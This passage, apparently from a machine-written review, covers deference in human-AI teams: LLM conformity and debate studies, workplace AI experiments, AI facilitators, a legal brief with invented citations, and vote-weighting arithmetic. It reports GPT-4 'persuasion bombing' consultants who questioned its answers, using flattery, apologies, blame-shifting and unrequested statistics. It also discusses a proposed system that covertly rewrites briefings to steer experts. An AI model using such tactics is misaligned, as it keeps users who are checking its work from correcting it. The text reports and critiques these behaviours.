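One or two wrong peers had little effect on the representative, but a wrong majority swayed it, even when the model was o4-mini, which can reason before answering. Still, the prompt told the representative to choose an answer "based on the responses generated by other agents", so it was partly following instructions when it conformed. Each additional wrong peer also replaced an honest one, which removed support for the right answer.

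More capable models were more persuasive. Qwen2.5 7B scored 30% on exam questions when three copies of itself argued against the right answer, and 23% when three copies of the larger Qwen2.5 14B did. Ko and colleagues call this perceived expertise, but the opposing models were unlabeled. The larger model's influence must have come from its words and arguments, which is closer to persuasion than to deference.

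When a lone opponent's argument grew from one sentence to three paragraphs, the accuracy of Qwen2.5 14B fell by about 10 points on stereotype questions whose text contained the answer, but hardly changed on those where the answer was "unknown". Opponents who presented themselves as experienced authorities were no more persuasive to the 7B model, but they misled the 14B model more often on exam questions. The 14B model is the more capable of the two, but two models are too few to establish that sensitivity to claims of expertise increases with capability.

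Models that debate one another can also agree on a wrong answer. Batra and colleagues compared three copies of a model that read each other's answers with three that reconsidered alone for the same number of rounds. Debate improved accuracy by at most about one percentage point over a simple vote on the first answers, and the copies that debated were unanimously wrong 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more often than those that reconsidered alone.

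The researchers also interrupted models that were about to change their answer, before the models had written any reasoning. In debate, Qwen3.5-9B already favoured its eventual new answer in 65% of these cases, compared with 22% when it reconsidered alone. Much of the reasoning it then wrote may therefore have justified a choice it had already made, much like the people who explained why they had chosen a jam they had rejected.

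### What carries over to teams with people

These results give a team reason to be careful about what it tells an assistant before asking for its view. An assistant's agreement with a figure is weaker support if it has already seen that figure, and an impressive title may pull its answer further toward it. Suppose someone at the engineering firm types in everyone's estimates for the pumping station and mentions only the head of department's title. The assistant may give the newest colleague's estimate little weight, despite her experience with that make of pump, and so reinforce the team's status order.

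How strongly this happens in practice is unknown, because no person took part in any of these group discussions. The experts, friends and physicians were lines of text, and a prompt assigned the senior and junior models their roles. In a real team, a department head can answer questions, and a junior colleague can object when the assistant overlooks her. People also react to the assistant's answer, and their reactions could correct its bias or strengthen it.

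In the survival tasks, small models averaged a named expert's view with the others' instead of deferring to it, while the models in the medical chain followed a named authority completely. The tasks, prompts and models all differed, so it is unclear what caused the contrast, and the results don't show that AI teammates in general defer too much or too little. Many of the models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, are also several generations old. A newer assistant may judge its colleagues' expertise better, but Ko and colleagues' results with Qwen2.5 14B are a reason to test whether more capable models are better at resisting confident claims of expertise, rather than assume it.

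## Field experiments, workplace records and surveys

Studies of working professionals can include people who have established careers and have known each other for years, unlike most laboratory groups. These studies rarely record what each person thought beforehand, so they are better at showing how work changes when AI is introduced than at showing who deferred to whom.

### Commercial and technical specialists

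*The Cybernetic Teammate* reports a 2024 experiment in which 791 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble each spent a day developing ideas for real problems in their business units. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, and with or without an assistant based on GPT-4. Each pair had one commercial specialist and one from research and development. The best proposals would go to the heads of the business units, so participants had a reason to try hard. Evaluators rated each proposal's quality and how technical it was, without knowing which participants had used AI.

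When people worked alone without AI, commercial specialists tended to propose commercial ideas and technical specialists tended to propose technical ones. This difference disappeared when people used AI.

Pairs showed a similar pattern. Without AI, their proposals tended to form two clusters, one commercial and one technical, while proposals from pairs with AI were spread around a single central point. *The Cybernetic Teammate* suggests that the clusters formed because proposals reflected the views of the more influential partner, and that AI reduced that partner's dominance.

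The evidence for this is thin, although it would be an important finding about deference. The researchers used a bimodality coefficient, which is about 0.33 for a bell curve, 0.555 for a flat distribution and 1 for two separate points. It was 0.564 without AI and 0.482 with AI, so even without AI the proposals were only slightly more bimodal than a flat distribution. The researchers didn't record what either partner favoured before they talked, so a technical proposal could have come from a dominant engineer or from two people who agreed that the problem was technical. They randomly chose which partner would share a screen and submit the proposal, and which specialist got this role made no significant difference.

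AI may also have balanced the proposals by becoming the dominant influence on them. Many participants submitted proposals in which more than 75% of the sentences came nearly word for word from the assistant. If two specialists both accept the assistant's text, their proposal will look balanced whether or not they listened to each other. However, people who keep a sentence are not always deferring to the assistant, because they may have asked for exactly that sentence and checked it. Some participants kept none of the assistant's sentences and apparently used the assistant only to think aloud.

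The quality scores suggest that AI can substitute for a knowledgeable colleague. Compared with people working alone without AI, pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher, individuals with AI 0.37 higher and pairs with AI 0.39 higher. Working alone with AI, employees who seldom worked on new products did about as well as pairs without AI that included someone who did such work regularly.

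However, people with AI seemed worse at judging their own ideas. Everyone wrote five ideas and chose one to develop. Pairs without AI chose the idea that evaluators rated highest about 50% of the time, compared with about 37% for individuals and pairs with AI. Choosing at random would give 20%. The researchers suggest that the assistant's praise may have impaired people's judgement, but they did not test this, and some participants may never have asked the assistant which idea to choose. The ideas chosen with AI were still better on average, because AI had improved all five.

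Most partners barely knew each other and worked together remotely for one day, so they had little of the shared history that real colleagues have. Procter & Gamble also gave money to Harvard Business School, which helped fund the research.

### Pairs writing advertisements

Ju and Aral (2026), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, recorded in much more detail how partners divided their work. Their 2,234 participants were Americans recruited online, so they had no careers at stake. Each had 40 minutes to produce advertisements for a think tank's annual report, working with either another participant or an AI agent based on GPT-4o. Both kinds of partner could chat, edit the text and choose or generate pictures. Participants did not learn until afterwards whether their partner was a person or an AI agent.

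People with an AI partner sent 62% more messages than people with a human partner. A larger share of their messages was about the task, and a smaller share was social or emotional. They tended to give instructions, such as asking for a picture of a professional-looking person at a desk. Human partners apologised for delays and negotiated over colours.

The AI wrote 58% of the text in its pairs, while the average share in human pairs is 50% by definition. Ju and Aral describe the difference as 17% more delegation. But a fast typist would also write more than half of the text without anyone deferring to them. The researchers identified the AI's work by sudden additions of more than ten characters, so they may have credited the AI with text that a person had pasted in.

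A better sign of deference would be whether people left the AI's words unchanged. People with an AI partner made 62% fewer edits to the text, but this count includes the keystrokes used to write a first draft, and the AI often wrote that draft. The count therefore does not measure how often people kept an AI's sentence that they would have changed if a person had written it.

Delegation was linked to better-rated text but not to better-rated pictures. Participants chose how much to delegate, so the link with better text may partly reflect who chose to delegate more. Overall, pairs with an AI wrote better text and chose worse pictures than human pairs did. When the researchers ran nearly 2,000 of the advertisements on the social network X, those from the two kinds of pair performed about equally well.

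People who recognised that their partner was an AI delegated more to it and sent more messages about the task. The label "AI" may make people more willing to hand over work, but people who let the AI write most of the text may also be more likely to recognise it because they see more of its writing. The measure of recognition was also loose. Participants rated their agreement that their partner was an AI from 1 to 7, and Ju and Aral counted the midpoint, 4, as believing that it was. By this measure, 94.5% of people with an AI partner were right, but only 57.6% of people with a human partner were. Some of those counted as mistaking a human for an AI may have been unsure.

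Both of these experiments assigned AI at random, so they are good evidence that it changes what people produce. Ju and Aral's experiment is also good evidence that AI changes how people talk to a partner. But neither experiment measures deference directly. Without each person's answer from before the collaboration, researchers cannot calculate a weight of advice or tell over-reliance from sensible use.

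### Consultants who challenged GPT-4

Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg and colleagues used conversation records to study what happens when professionals doubt an AI assistant. Consultants at Boston Consulting Group used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. According to Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, the researchers logged 4,339 prompts and analysed 72 consultants who tried to validate the model's answers. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, gives the number of consultants as 244. Most likely, 244 consultants did the task and 72 of them challenged the model. The prompts would then average about 18 for each of the 244, which is more plausible for a single task than 60 for each of the 72.

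The researchers sorted the tactics in the model's replies into Aristotle's three kinds of appeal. Appeals to credibility included laying out calculations and apologising for an error while calling it minor. In one reply, the model blamed its confusion on the consultant's failure to provide any financial data. Appeals to logic included precise-looking figures and comparisons that supported the original recommendation. Appeals to emotion included agreeing with the consultant and writing "we", as if the two were partners.

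When consultants questioned an answer, GPT-4 tended to add statistics that supported it. If they persisted, its replies included apologies, flattery and promises of transparency, but its conclusion stayed the same. After further challenges, it used a wider mix of tactics. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that it gave users large amounts of data and analysis they had not asked for. Randazzo and colleagues call this pattern persuasion bombing.

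A consultant who takes such a fluent defence as a sign of competence may become more confident in a wrong answer after checking it.

The records have no comparison group, which limits what they can prove. Consultants who remain unconvinced keep asking, so the longest conversations would contain the most tactics even if the model did not react to pressure. A human analyst defending the same recommendation might have used just as many. The categories also include good behaviour, since a correct recalculation is an appeal to logic and an honest apology can make a speaker more credible. The records show only how the model responded. To find out whether its tactics made consultants give in, researchers would need to compare these consultants with others who got plain, neutral replies to the same challenges.

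Downes, a commentator on educational technology, objects that the model dates from 2023 and that the task may not have a correct answer. The first objection is sound, because results from one old model are weak evidence of how current models respond to a challenge. Models also do not always defend their answers when challenged. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, GPT-4.5 often gave in when defending one of its false answers.

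The second objection is weaker. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave the same firm's consultants a similar brand-selection task, designed to have a correct answer that GPT-4 would tend to miss. About 84% of the consultants without AI found this answer, compared with 60% to 70% of those using GPT-4. This experiment was randomised and had a control group, so it is stronger evidence of over-reliance than the conversation records, although it does not show whether the model's rhetoric was the cause.

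### A captain and a legal brief

Official investigations reconstruct single decisions in far more detail than most experiments do. On 28 December 1978, United Airlines Flight 173 was approaching Portland, Oregon, when its crew noticed a problem with the landing gear. The captain kept the plane circling for about an hour while the crew looked into it and prepared the passengers for an emergency landing. The plane ran out of fuel and crashed in a suburb, killing 10 of the 189 people on board.

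The other two flight crew members had raised fuel. About 25 minutes before the crash, the captain told the flight engineer to allow for another 15 minutes in the air. The engineer replied that this would "really run us low on fuel here". The captain did not change the plan. When the first officer later warned that they were losing an engine, the captain twice asked why, and the first officer said the reason was fuel.

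In its 1979 report, the US National Transportation Safety Board found that the probable cause was the captain's failure to monitor the fuel and respond properly to the crew's warnings. It attributed this failure to his preoccupation with the landing gear. It also found that the other two crew members had contributed, either by not fully grasping how serious the situation was or by failing to get their concern across.

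The crew's remarks fit expectation states theory, which predicts that juniors tend to hint at a problem and then leave the decision to the person of higher rank. But the Board's wording leaves open whether the first officer and engineer realised how little time was left. If they did not, their failure to insist was not deference. The captain may also have discounted the warnings because of their lower rank, or may have been too focused on the landing gear to take in a warning from anyone.

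In a well-documented example from a California lawsuit against the insurer State Farm, a lawyer at the firm Ellis George used several AI tools, including some made for legal research, to outline a brief. The lawyer sent the outline to colleagues on the case at another firm, K&L Gates, who put its contents into the brief. They did not know it came from AI and did not ask, and nobody at either firm checked the citations before filing.

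Michael Wilner, a retired judge whom the court had appointed to handle disputes in the case, described these events in an order in May 2025. About nine of the brief's 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cited cases did not exist. When Wilner asked about two of the citations, the lawyers removed them and filed a new version that still contained errors from the AI. Wilner admitted that he found the cited cases persuasive at first and discovered the problem only when he tried to look them up. He ordered the firms to pay about $31,000.

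In this case, the first lawyer deferred to the AI by relying on its output without checking it, and the lawyers at K&L Gates deferred to a colleague. By the time the invented cases reached them, the AI's work carried a respected lawyer's name and no label warning that it came from an AI. A citation takes only minutes to check, while a pumping station takes hours to repair, so the case also shows that people may defer even when they could easily find out the truth.

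Neither case shows how often such failures happen. Safety boards investigate crashes, not flights on which a junior officer persuades the captain to land. Courts likewise have no reason to write about a lawyer who caught an invented case before filing.

### What professionals say about checking

Meske, Hermanns and Brachten (2026), in *The GenAI Who Knew Too Little*, interviewed 14 people who regularly used generative AI at work, 11 of them daily or almost daily. The participants trusted it to improve text whose content they had already checked, but not to supply new facts, which they said they verified. They felt less need to verify what colleagues, especially senior ones, told them. One participant would accept a supervisor's word because "he is much, much smarter than I am".

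On this account, whether people check what someone says still depends on that person's rank, and they treat AI as a knowledgeable subordinate. Participants described their relationship with it as that of a boss and an employee, or a customer and a service provider. One participant thought the AI might know a bit more than they did, but still decided what to accept from it. In Ju and Aral's experiment, the people who gave the AI orders while it wrote most of the text behaved similarly.

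Meske and colleagues found that transactive memory worked in only one direction with AI. Participants had learned what the assistant was good at, but it lost any information about what they knew whenever they started a new conversation. Assistants that store notes about their users may have reduced this loss since the interviews. The assistant also never started a conversation to ask them something, as a colleague would. Participants who found the AI unreliable kept asking it and added a step to check its answers, although transactive memory theory would predict that they would stop consulting it.

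People may overstate how much they check, however. Meske and colleagues cite work by Celiktutan and colleagues in which people believed that they themselves used AI mainly for inspiration but that others used it to outsource their work, which cannot be true of everyone. At Procter & Gamble, researchers compared the assistant's text with the final proposals and found that many people had kept most of what it wrote.

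In a larger survey by Lee and colleagues, described in Akgun and Toker's *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?* (2026), 319 knowledge workers reported on 936 tasks they had done with AI. People who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those who were more confident in themselves, or in their ability to evaluate its output, reported more. This is consistent with deference, but it does not show that confidence in the AI caused people to check less. They may have trusted it more on easy tasks, where there was less to check.

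Akgun and Toker surveyed 891 college students in the United States and Türkiye. Students' confidence in working with AI did not directly predict whether they reported thinking critically about its output. More confident students tended to have more experience with AI, but experience predicted critical thinking only through how students divided work with the AI and whether they reworked its output. The survey measured critical thinking with a single yes-or-no question about whether students had ever done it on a particular academic task, and students lack the expertise and colleagues of a professional team.

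### Asking AI before asking a colleague

AI can also change influence in a team by changing whom people ask. The knowledge workers Meske and colleagues interviewed often asked AI before asking a person. In *A Preliminary Study on the Impact of AI* (2026), a software developer describes asking AI instead of colleagues and therefore working "mostly on my own". Another felt isolated, and participants said mentoring had weakened. Some teams were also trying to use AI together, for example by writing prompts as a group.

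People may make this shift partly because asking a colleague can reveal ignorance or leave them owing a favor. *AI-Induced Social Erosion* (2026) cites a study by Zhai and Qu in which workers who got help from AI felt more autonomous and less indebted than those helped by colleagues, and so sought more help from AI later. People may therefore choose AI to avoid an awkward conversation, even when they think a colleague knows more.

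This can make deference harder to avoid. *At What Cost?* (2026) points out that developers mostly seek help when they lack knowledge, including the knowledge to judge whether an answer is right. They therefore turn to AI when they are least able to check its answers, and if they no longer ask colleagues, nobody else sees those answers either. The paper warns of this but does not measure how often it happens.

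*AI-Induced Social Erosion* reports that using language models for work tasks made people less inclined to ask colleagues for help. This finding concerns intentions, which may not match behaviour. Someone who expects to ask colleagues less may ask just as often once a deadline approaches or the assistant fails.

Annunziata, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Joins the Team!*, found the opposite pattern among 152 software professionals who all used AI. Those who reported using it more discerningly, knowing which tasks to give it and where their own knowledge was better, also reported consulting colleagues more often about their expertise. People who scored one standard deviation higher on discerning use scored, on average, about a quarter of a standard deviation higher on consultation, so discerning use accounted for only about 6% of the variation in consultation.

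The survey does not show that AI leads people to consult colleagues more. Everyone in it used AI at least about half the time, so there were no non-users for comparison, and conscientious people may both use AI carefully and talk to their colleagues. The measure of consultation was also weak, because answers to its three questions agreed only loosely (Cronbach's alpha was 0.40, and researchers usually want at least 0.70). About two-thirds of the respondents came from a paid online panel, and about 17% of those rushed through the questionnaire.

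These results are consistent with each other if how much people use AI and how they use it have different effects. A developer who sends every question to AI would talk to colleagues less, while one who knows its limits would save the harder questions for them. To test this, researchers could give randomly chosen teams access to an AI assistant and count the questions colleagues ask one another before and after.

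If people asked their colleagues fewer questions, the whole team would be affected. Annunziata and colleagues explain that team members keep their knowledge of who knows what up to date by repeatedly consulting one another. Suppose an engineer asks an AI assistant how to drain the pumping station instead of asking around the office. Even if the answer is good, the engineer misses a chance to learn that the newest colleague has repaired this make of pump. The next time the team needs an estimate, it will have less reason to ask her and will be more likely to go by rank.

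### Comparing work with the laboratory

Flight 173 is consistent with Torrance's findings on bomber crews, where pilots' rank gave them influence even when they were wrong. At Procter & Gamble, researchers randomly assigned who would submit the proposal, and this role made as little detectable difference as the titles did in Zhong's experiments.

The consultants' conversations with GPT-4 also resemble the debates in which AI out-argued experts, in that the AI quickly produced large amounts of information in both. The consultants' records suggest that professionals face this volume of claims during their work, as they try to check an answer.

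Results on confidence are harder to reconcile. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, people's confidence moved towards the AI's and often became too high. At Procter & Gamble, people with AI produced better proposals than people working alone without it, but were 9.2 percentage points less likely to expect their proposal to rank in the top 10%. However, Li and colleagues asked people how sure they were of an answer, while people at Procter & Gamble judged how they compared with everyone else. Those with AI may also have assumed that their competitors had it too.

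Interviewees said they checked AI's answers but accepted their supervisor's word, whereas in many experiments AI persuaded people more than humans did. These findings may not conflict, because the humans in those experiments were strangers, debaters or an unnamed colleague, never the participant's own boss, who has a track record and some power over their career. A boss may also pass on an AI's answer without saying so, as the lawyer at Ellis George did with the outline. The team may then accept an answer it would have checked if it had known the answer came from AI.

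## Team designs that have been tested

Telling people how accurate each person or system is does not reliably stop them from deferring to the wrong one. Some researchers have therefore changed how the team works, such as by having an AI run the discussion without giving an opinion, or by hiding an AI's answer until people have given theirs. Most of these trials lasted a single session, and some measured how people felt about the decision but not whether it was right.

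### AI as facilitator

Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, gave 138 groups of three strangers a hidden-profile task about hiring a professor. Everyone knew that the right candidate was the one with the most attributes rated "exceptional". Each candidate had ten attributes. All three members saw the same four, and each also saw two that nobody else saw. Each member's own facts favoured a different candidate.

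Two-thirds of the groups had help from a GPT-5 facilitator, which could read the chat but not the candidates' ratings. When someone posted a message, the model scored how useful it would be to summarise the discussion, nudge a quiet member or argue for another option. If the highest score was above 70 out of 100, it wrote the corresponding message. In some groups the members shared one facilitator, while in others each member had a private one.

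All three members chose the right candidate in 15 of 46 groups without a facilitator (32.6%) and 26 of 46 groups with either kind of facilitator (56.5%). The model did not have the correct answer, so groups could not have improved simply by deferring to it.

It is less clear what did improve the groups' choices. Groups with a shared facilitator mentioned an average of 2.3 of the right candidate's six private attributes, compared with 1.7 for groups without a facilitator. But groups with private facilitators chose correctly just as often as those with a shared one, even though they mentioned only 1.9, which was not a significant increase over groups without a facilitator.

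Part of the gain may come from how the researchers counted successes. A group succeeded only if all three members voted for the right candidate, and groups with a facilitator were much more likely to agree on a candidate, right or wrong. Without a facilitator, some of the successful groups might have voted two to one for the right candidate. In a team that decides by majority, those two votes would be enough, so persuading the third member would not improve the decision.

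Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, tested an AI facilitator and found that groups shared more information, but found no improvement in their decisions. In the experiment, 281 groups of five chose a city to host a sporting event. In some groups, GPT-4o posted every 90 seconds to draw people out and keep track of pros and cons. Every member contributed at least one new fact in 61% of these groups, compared with 39% of groups without a facilitator, and the groups with GPT-4o mentioned about three more of the 30 facts. Of the groups with GPT-4o, 23% chose the best city, compared with 31% without a facilitator and 30% with an untrained human facilitator, but these differences could easily be chance.

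Most groups had mentioned enough facts to find the answer. If they had added up the good and bad points they mentioned, 63% of the groups with the AI facilitator and 60% of those without a facilitator would have chosen the best city. Their choices depended more on what they had heard about the city everyone favoured at the start than on what they had heard about the best one. Sharing more facts helps little if people discount the facts against their favourite.

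This may be why the two experiments differ. In the city task, all five members started with the same wrong favourite, so anyone who doubted it faced a majority. In the hiring task, no wrong candidate started with a majority. The hiring groups also had an explicit rule for comparing candidates, a bonus for choosing correctly and a newer model that chose when to speak. A facilitator will probably help less than the hiring experiment suggests when all members of a team start out favouring the same wrong answer.

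A facilitator can also change a decision without stating a view. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) had 879 people in groups of three hold five-minute discussions about how to divide a real $7,200 among charities. AI facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, but most groups agreed so closely anyway that there was little room for improvement.

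The facilitators did affect where the money went. In the larger of the two experiments, people gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less with a facilitator that questioned weak reasoning than with no facilitator, and 3.8 points less with one that mainly summarised. From the transcripts, Parisi and colleagues suspect that the facilitators repeated unusual proposals, which then became anchors. They had not planned to analyse these shifts and looked at nine charities, so the largest shift is probably somewhat overstated. There is no correct way to divide the money, so the shift can't be called an error, but a team that thinks its facilitator is neutral would want to know about it.

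Many participants said the AI facilitator made the discussion more inclusive, but some members dominated the chat as much as before, and people wrote slightly fewer messages. Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion". That may be too harsh, because message counts do not show whose ideas the group took up. Participants' preferences are still a poor guide to choosing a facilitator. In the smaller experiment, participants preferred Gemini 2.5 Flash to a Claude model that wrote less than half as much as Gemini did. Gemini wrote about 540 words per discussion, while the three people together wrote about 116.

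### Speaking up for a junior member

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, tested an AI that challenges the majority. They put 48 Koreans into groups of three "seniors" and one "junior", and told everyone that the seniors would decide whether the junior got a bonus. The instructions gave the seniors reasons to prefer a cautious option and the junior reasons to prefer an ambitious one. Each group held one discussion without AI and one in which GPT-4o questioned the majority's view about every eight messages.

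With the AI, juniors' satisfaction with the decision rose from 4.1 to 5.0 on a seven-point scale, and seniors' satisfaction rose too. Juniors did not feel significantly safer speaking up. The contrarian AI in Yan and colleagues' experiment made people feel less safe, so occasional polite questions may do less harm than constant objections.

A larger study by the same team, *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), tried to protect the junior more directly. It let some juniors send their views privately to the AI, which reworded them and posted them as its own. The AI also posted counterarguments it had generated itself, so the seniors could not tell which were which.

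This backfired. Juniors rated their psychological safety at 3.2, compared with 4.3 without AI, and felt they had less influence. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," one senior said. The disguise hid the junior's name, but it also removed whatever weight the seniors would have given a colleague's argument. Juniors then watched the group dismiss their argument. The "AI" label gave a person's argument less credit than it deserved, the reverse of the State Farm case, where a lawyer's name gave an AI's text too much.

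Only about a dozen juniors used each version of the AI. The two papers report the same average and spread for juniors' psychological safety with AI counterarguments, so the second study probably includes the groups from the first and does not confirm it independently. Neither study measured accuracy, and groups in the larger one still chose what the seniors preferred about 80% of the time. The results are a reason not to present a colleague's view as the AI's, but they do not show that an AI critic gives juniors more say.

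### Who answers first

A common way to guard against over-reliance on AI is to have people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. *Five Degrees of Separation*, by Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, compared this with other arrangements in four studies of medical diagnosis. The table shows how often each arrangement gave the right answer.

| Arrangement | Knee MRI | Heart recordings (ECG) | Spine X-rays | Endoscopy |
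|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 76% | 54% | 79% | 77% |
| AI alone | 80% | 70% | 78% | 82% |
| Clinician sees the AI's answer along with the case | 84% | 82% | not tested | not tested |
| Clinician answers, sees the AI's answer, then decides | 77% | 66% | 88% | 80% |
| Second clinician decides if the first disagrees with the AI | 87% | 63% | 89% | 85% |

In the two studies that compared both approaches, clinicians who answered before seeing the AI's answer did worse than those who saw it straight away. They also did worse than the AI alone in three of the four studies. Perhaps people who have committed to an answer are reluctant to change it, even when the AI is right.

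The 82% accuracy of clinicians who saw the AI's ECG answer straight away looks almost too good. If people and the AI made independent errors, at least one of them would be right 86% of the time, so the clinicians would have had to choose the right answer almost every time either had it. The two ECG arrangements had different participants, 44 in all, and one group may have been more skilled.

The last arrangement in the table involves the least interaction, since neither clinician ever sees the AI's answer. If the first clinician and the AI agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second clinician judges the case afresh and that answer is final. For a yes-or-no question, this amounts to a majority vote among two people and the AI. If clinicians are right with probability H, the AI is right with probability A, and all errors are independent, the accuracy is

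HA + (1 − H)AH + H(1 − A)H.

The first term covers cases where the first clinician and the AI are both right. The other two cover cases where they disagree and the second clinician sides with whichever is right. For the MRI study, the terms add up to 0.608 + 0.146 + 0.116 = 0.87, which matches the result.

The log-odds weights show why this worked for MRI but not for ECGs. For MRI, two clinicians who are each right 76% of the time have a combined weight of 2.31, enough to outweigh an AI that is right 80% of the time (1.39). For ECGs, two people who are each right 54% of the time have a combined weight of only 0.32, less than the 0.85 of the AI they could overrule.

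However, Cabitza and colleagues only simulated this arrangement, drawing at random from answers that clinicians had given before seeing the AI's. A real second reader might judge differently if she knew that her colleague and the AI had disagreed. Clinicians also seem to share some mistakes, because the simulation gave 85% for endoscopy, while the formula predicts about 88%. The arrangement also takes extra work. In the MRI study, the first clinician and the AI agreed on 68% of cases, so 100 scans would need 132 readings.

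Natali, Marconi and colleagues, in *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, compared showing an AI's answer before and after discussion in teams of four students solving logic puzzles. Everyone answered alone first. Some teams then saw the AI's answer and talked for two minutes. Others talked for one minute, chose an answer, and had another minute to reconsider it after seeing the AI's. The AI was right on 13 of the 19 puzzles (68%). Teams that saw its answer before talking were right 79% of the time, and those that talked first were right 75%.

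There were only about six teams, and those that talked first had half as long to consider the AI's answer, so the results are weak evidence about which order is better. Both talking and the AI may have helped. In teams that talked first, a confidence-weighted vote of members' private answers would have been right 50% of the time. The teams' actual answers were right 58% of the time after talking and 75% of the time after they also saw the AI's answer.

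These studies do not support a general rule that people should answer first, but private first answers are still useful as a record of who influenced whom.

### Showing who is likelier to be right

An AI's confidence helps people decide whether to follow it only if they also know how likely they are to be right themselves. In *Who Should I Trust*, Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023) estimated the AI's and the participant's chances of being right in each case. Participants predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. A program turned each participant's early answers into simple rules, which the participant could correct. It then estimated the participant's chance of being right from how often those rules gave the right answer in similar cases where the income was known.

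The researchers used these estimates in three ways and compared the results with 289 participants.

| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 70% |
| Person alone | 72% |
| Person sees the AI's answer and confidence | 72% |
| Person also sees who is likelier to be right | 76% |
| AI answers first only when it is likelier to be right | 77% |
| AI's answer stays hidden when the person is likelier to be right | 75% |

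Only the 77% figure was significantly better than the result of showing the AI's confidence alone. The gains came mostly from people following wrong advice less often. Smith and van Wagoner found that charts of an AI's accuracy made little difference, but those charts described only the AI, while these estimates compared the person and the AI on the case at hand.

The method needs past cases with known answers and some work from each user. Among people who saw their estimated chance of being right, about a quarter doubted that a program could judge their ability, and another quarter ignored the estimates. People also sometimes missed correct advice because the AI's answer was hidden.

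### Changing how sure people feel

Later research turned to people's confidence in themselves, including a 2024 study by several of the same researchers on calibrating it. In *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Takayanagi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2025) propose moving a person's confidence to whatever level would make them use the AI well.

In one experiment, 121 people in Britain read short company reports, predicted whether the share price would rise or fall, and then saw an AI's prediction. When the AI disagreed with them, they switched to its answer 42% of the time if they had been unsure and 23% if they had been confident. The paper concludes that shaping confidence could improve team performance by nearly 50%.

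When the AI disagreed and was right, unsure people accepted its advice 41% of the time and confident people 28% of the time. The first rate is 48% higher than the second, but the difference is only 13 percentage points, and it measures acceptance of correct advice, not overall accuracy. Unsure people also accepted 43% of the wrong advice, so lowering someone's confidence would probably make them accept good and bad advice alike. To choose whose confidence to lower, a system would need a way to identify when the AI was right, and it could then give people that information directly.

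Takayanagi and colleagues suggest changing people's confidence through the tone of what they read. Each report came in neutral, positive and negative versions with the same facts, and people made more confident predictions after reading the positive and negative ones. But people gave their prediction and confidence with a single slider, from −100 for a fall to 100 for a rise, so a positive report may have changed their prediction as well as their confidence in it. The researchers imagine a system that detects when an expert is likely to lose confidence and rewrites her briefing so that she relies on her own judgement.

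The ethical objection is that such a system would steer the expert by secretly altering her evidence. She could not weigh an influence she did not know about, yet she would have to answer for the decision. Whoever chose the target could use the same method to make her defer to a bad model. Every briefing has some tone, and even a neutral one affects confidence, but that does not justify choosing the tone to lead the reader to a particular decision.

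The objection is weaker if the expert has agreed to the rewriting and can read the original. A transparent alternative is to tell her that in markets like this one, she has been right 65% of the time and the AI 55%. Giving an overconfident user an AI that understates its confidence raises the same problem, because it also relies on misinforming the user.

### A design for three people and an AI

Suppose the three colleagues from the pumping-station example now judge from sound recordings whether pump bearings are worn. The newest colleague is right 70% of the time, and the head of department and the fast talker are each right 60% of the time. An AI is right 80% of the time overall, but only 55% of the time on one unfamiliar make of pump.

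Of every 1,000 recordings, 200 come from that make. The AI gets 110 of these right, so it must get 690 of the other 800 right to reach 80% overall. Its accuracy on the other makes is therefore 86%.

The log-odds rule gives the newest colleague a weight of 0.85 and the other two 0.41 each, about 1.66 in total. The AI's weight depends on which accuracy figure the team uses.

| AI's accuracy | AI's weight | What the weights recommend |
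|---|---|---|
| 80% (all pumps) | 1.39 | Follow the AI unless all three people disagree with it |
| 86% (other makes) | 1.84 | Always follow the AI |
| 55% (unfamiliar make) | 0.20 | Follow the majority of the four, and side with the newest colleague in a tie |

The overall figure gives the AI too much weight on the unfamiliar make of pump and too little on the others. Suppose the newest colleague and the head of department think a pump of the unfamiliar make has a worn bearing, while the AI and the fast talker disagree. With the overall weight of 1.39 for the AI, its side wins by 1.79 to 1.25. With the correct weight, its side loses by 0.61 to 1.25. On the other makes, the overall weight lets the three people overrule the AI when they should not.

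The next table shows how many recordings each rule would get right, assuming that errors are independent and that people do equally well on all makes.

| Rule | Unfamiliar make (of 200) | Other makes (of 800) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three people vote on everything | 139 | 557 | 696 |
| The AI decides everything | 110 | 690 | 800 |
| All four count, with the AI at 1.39 | 127 | 685 | 812 |
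| People vote on the unfamiliar make, AI decides the rest | 139 | 690 | 829 |
| All four count, with a separate AI weight for each kind of pump | 142 | 690 | 832 |

Dividing the work by make of pump is almost as good as using the ideal weights and much simpler. The newest colleague deciding alone would get 140 of the 200 right and a vote would get 139, so the team does not need to know who its best member is. But the votes must be independent. If the other two repeat the head of department's answer, the team will get only 120 right. The advantage of voting also depends on how accurate people are on this make, so the team should measure that too.

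### When to follow the AI outright

A team should follow an AI outright when the AI's weight is greater than the combined weight of everyone who judges independently of it. The three people on this team have combined odds of 7/3 × 3/2 × 3/2 = 5.25 to 1, which is equivalent to being right 84% of the time. The team should therefore follow an AI that is right 86% of the time, even if all three people disagree with it.

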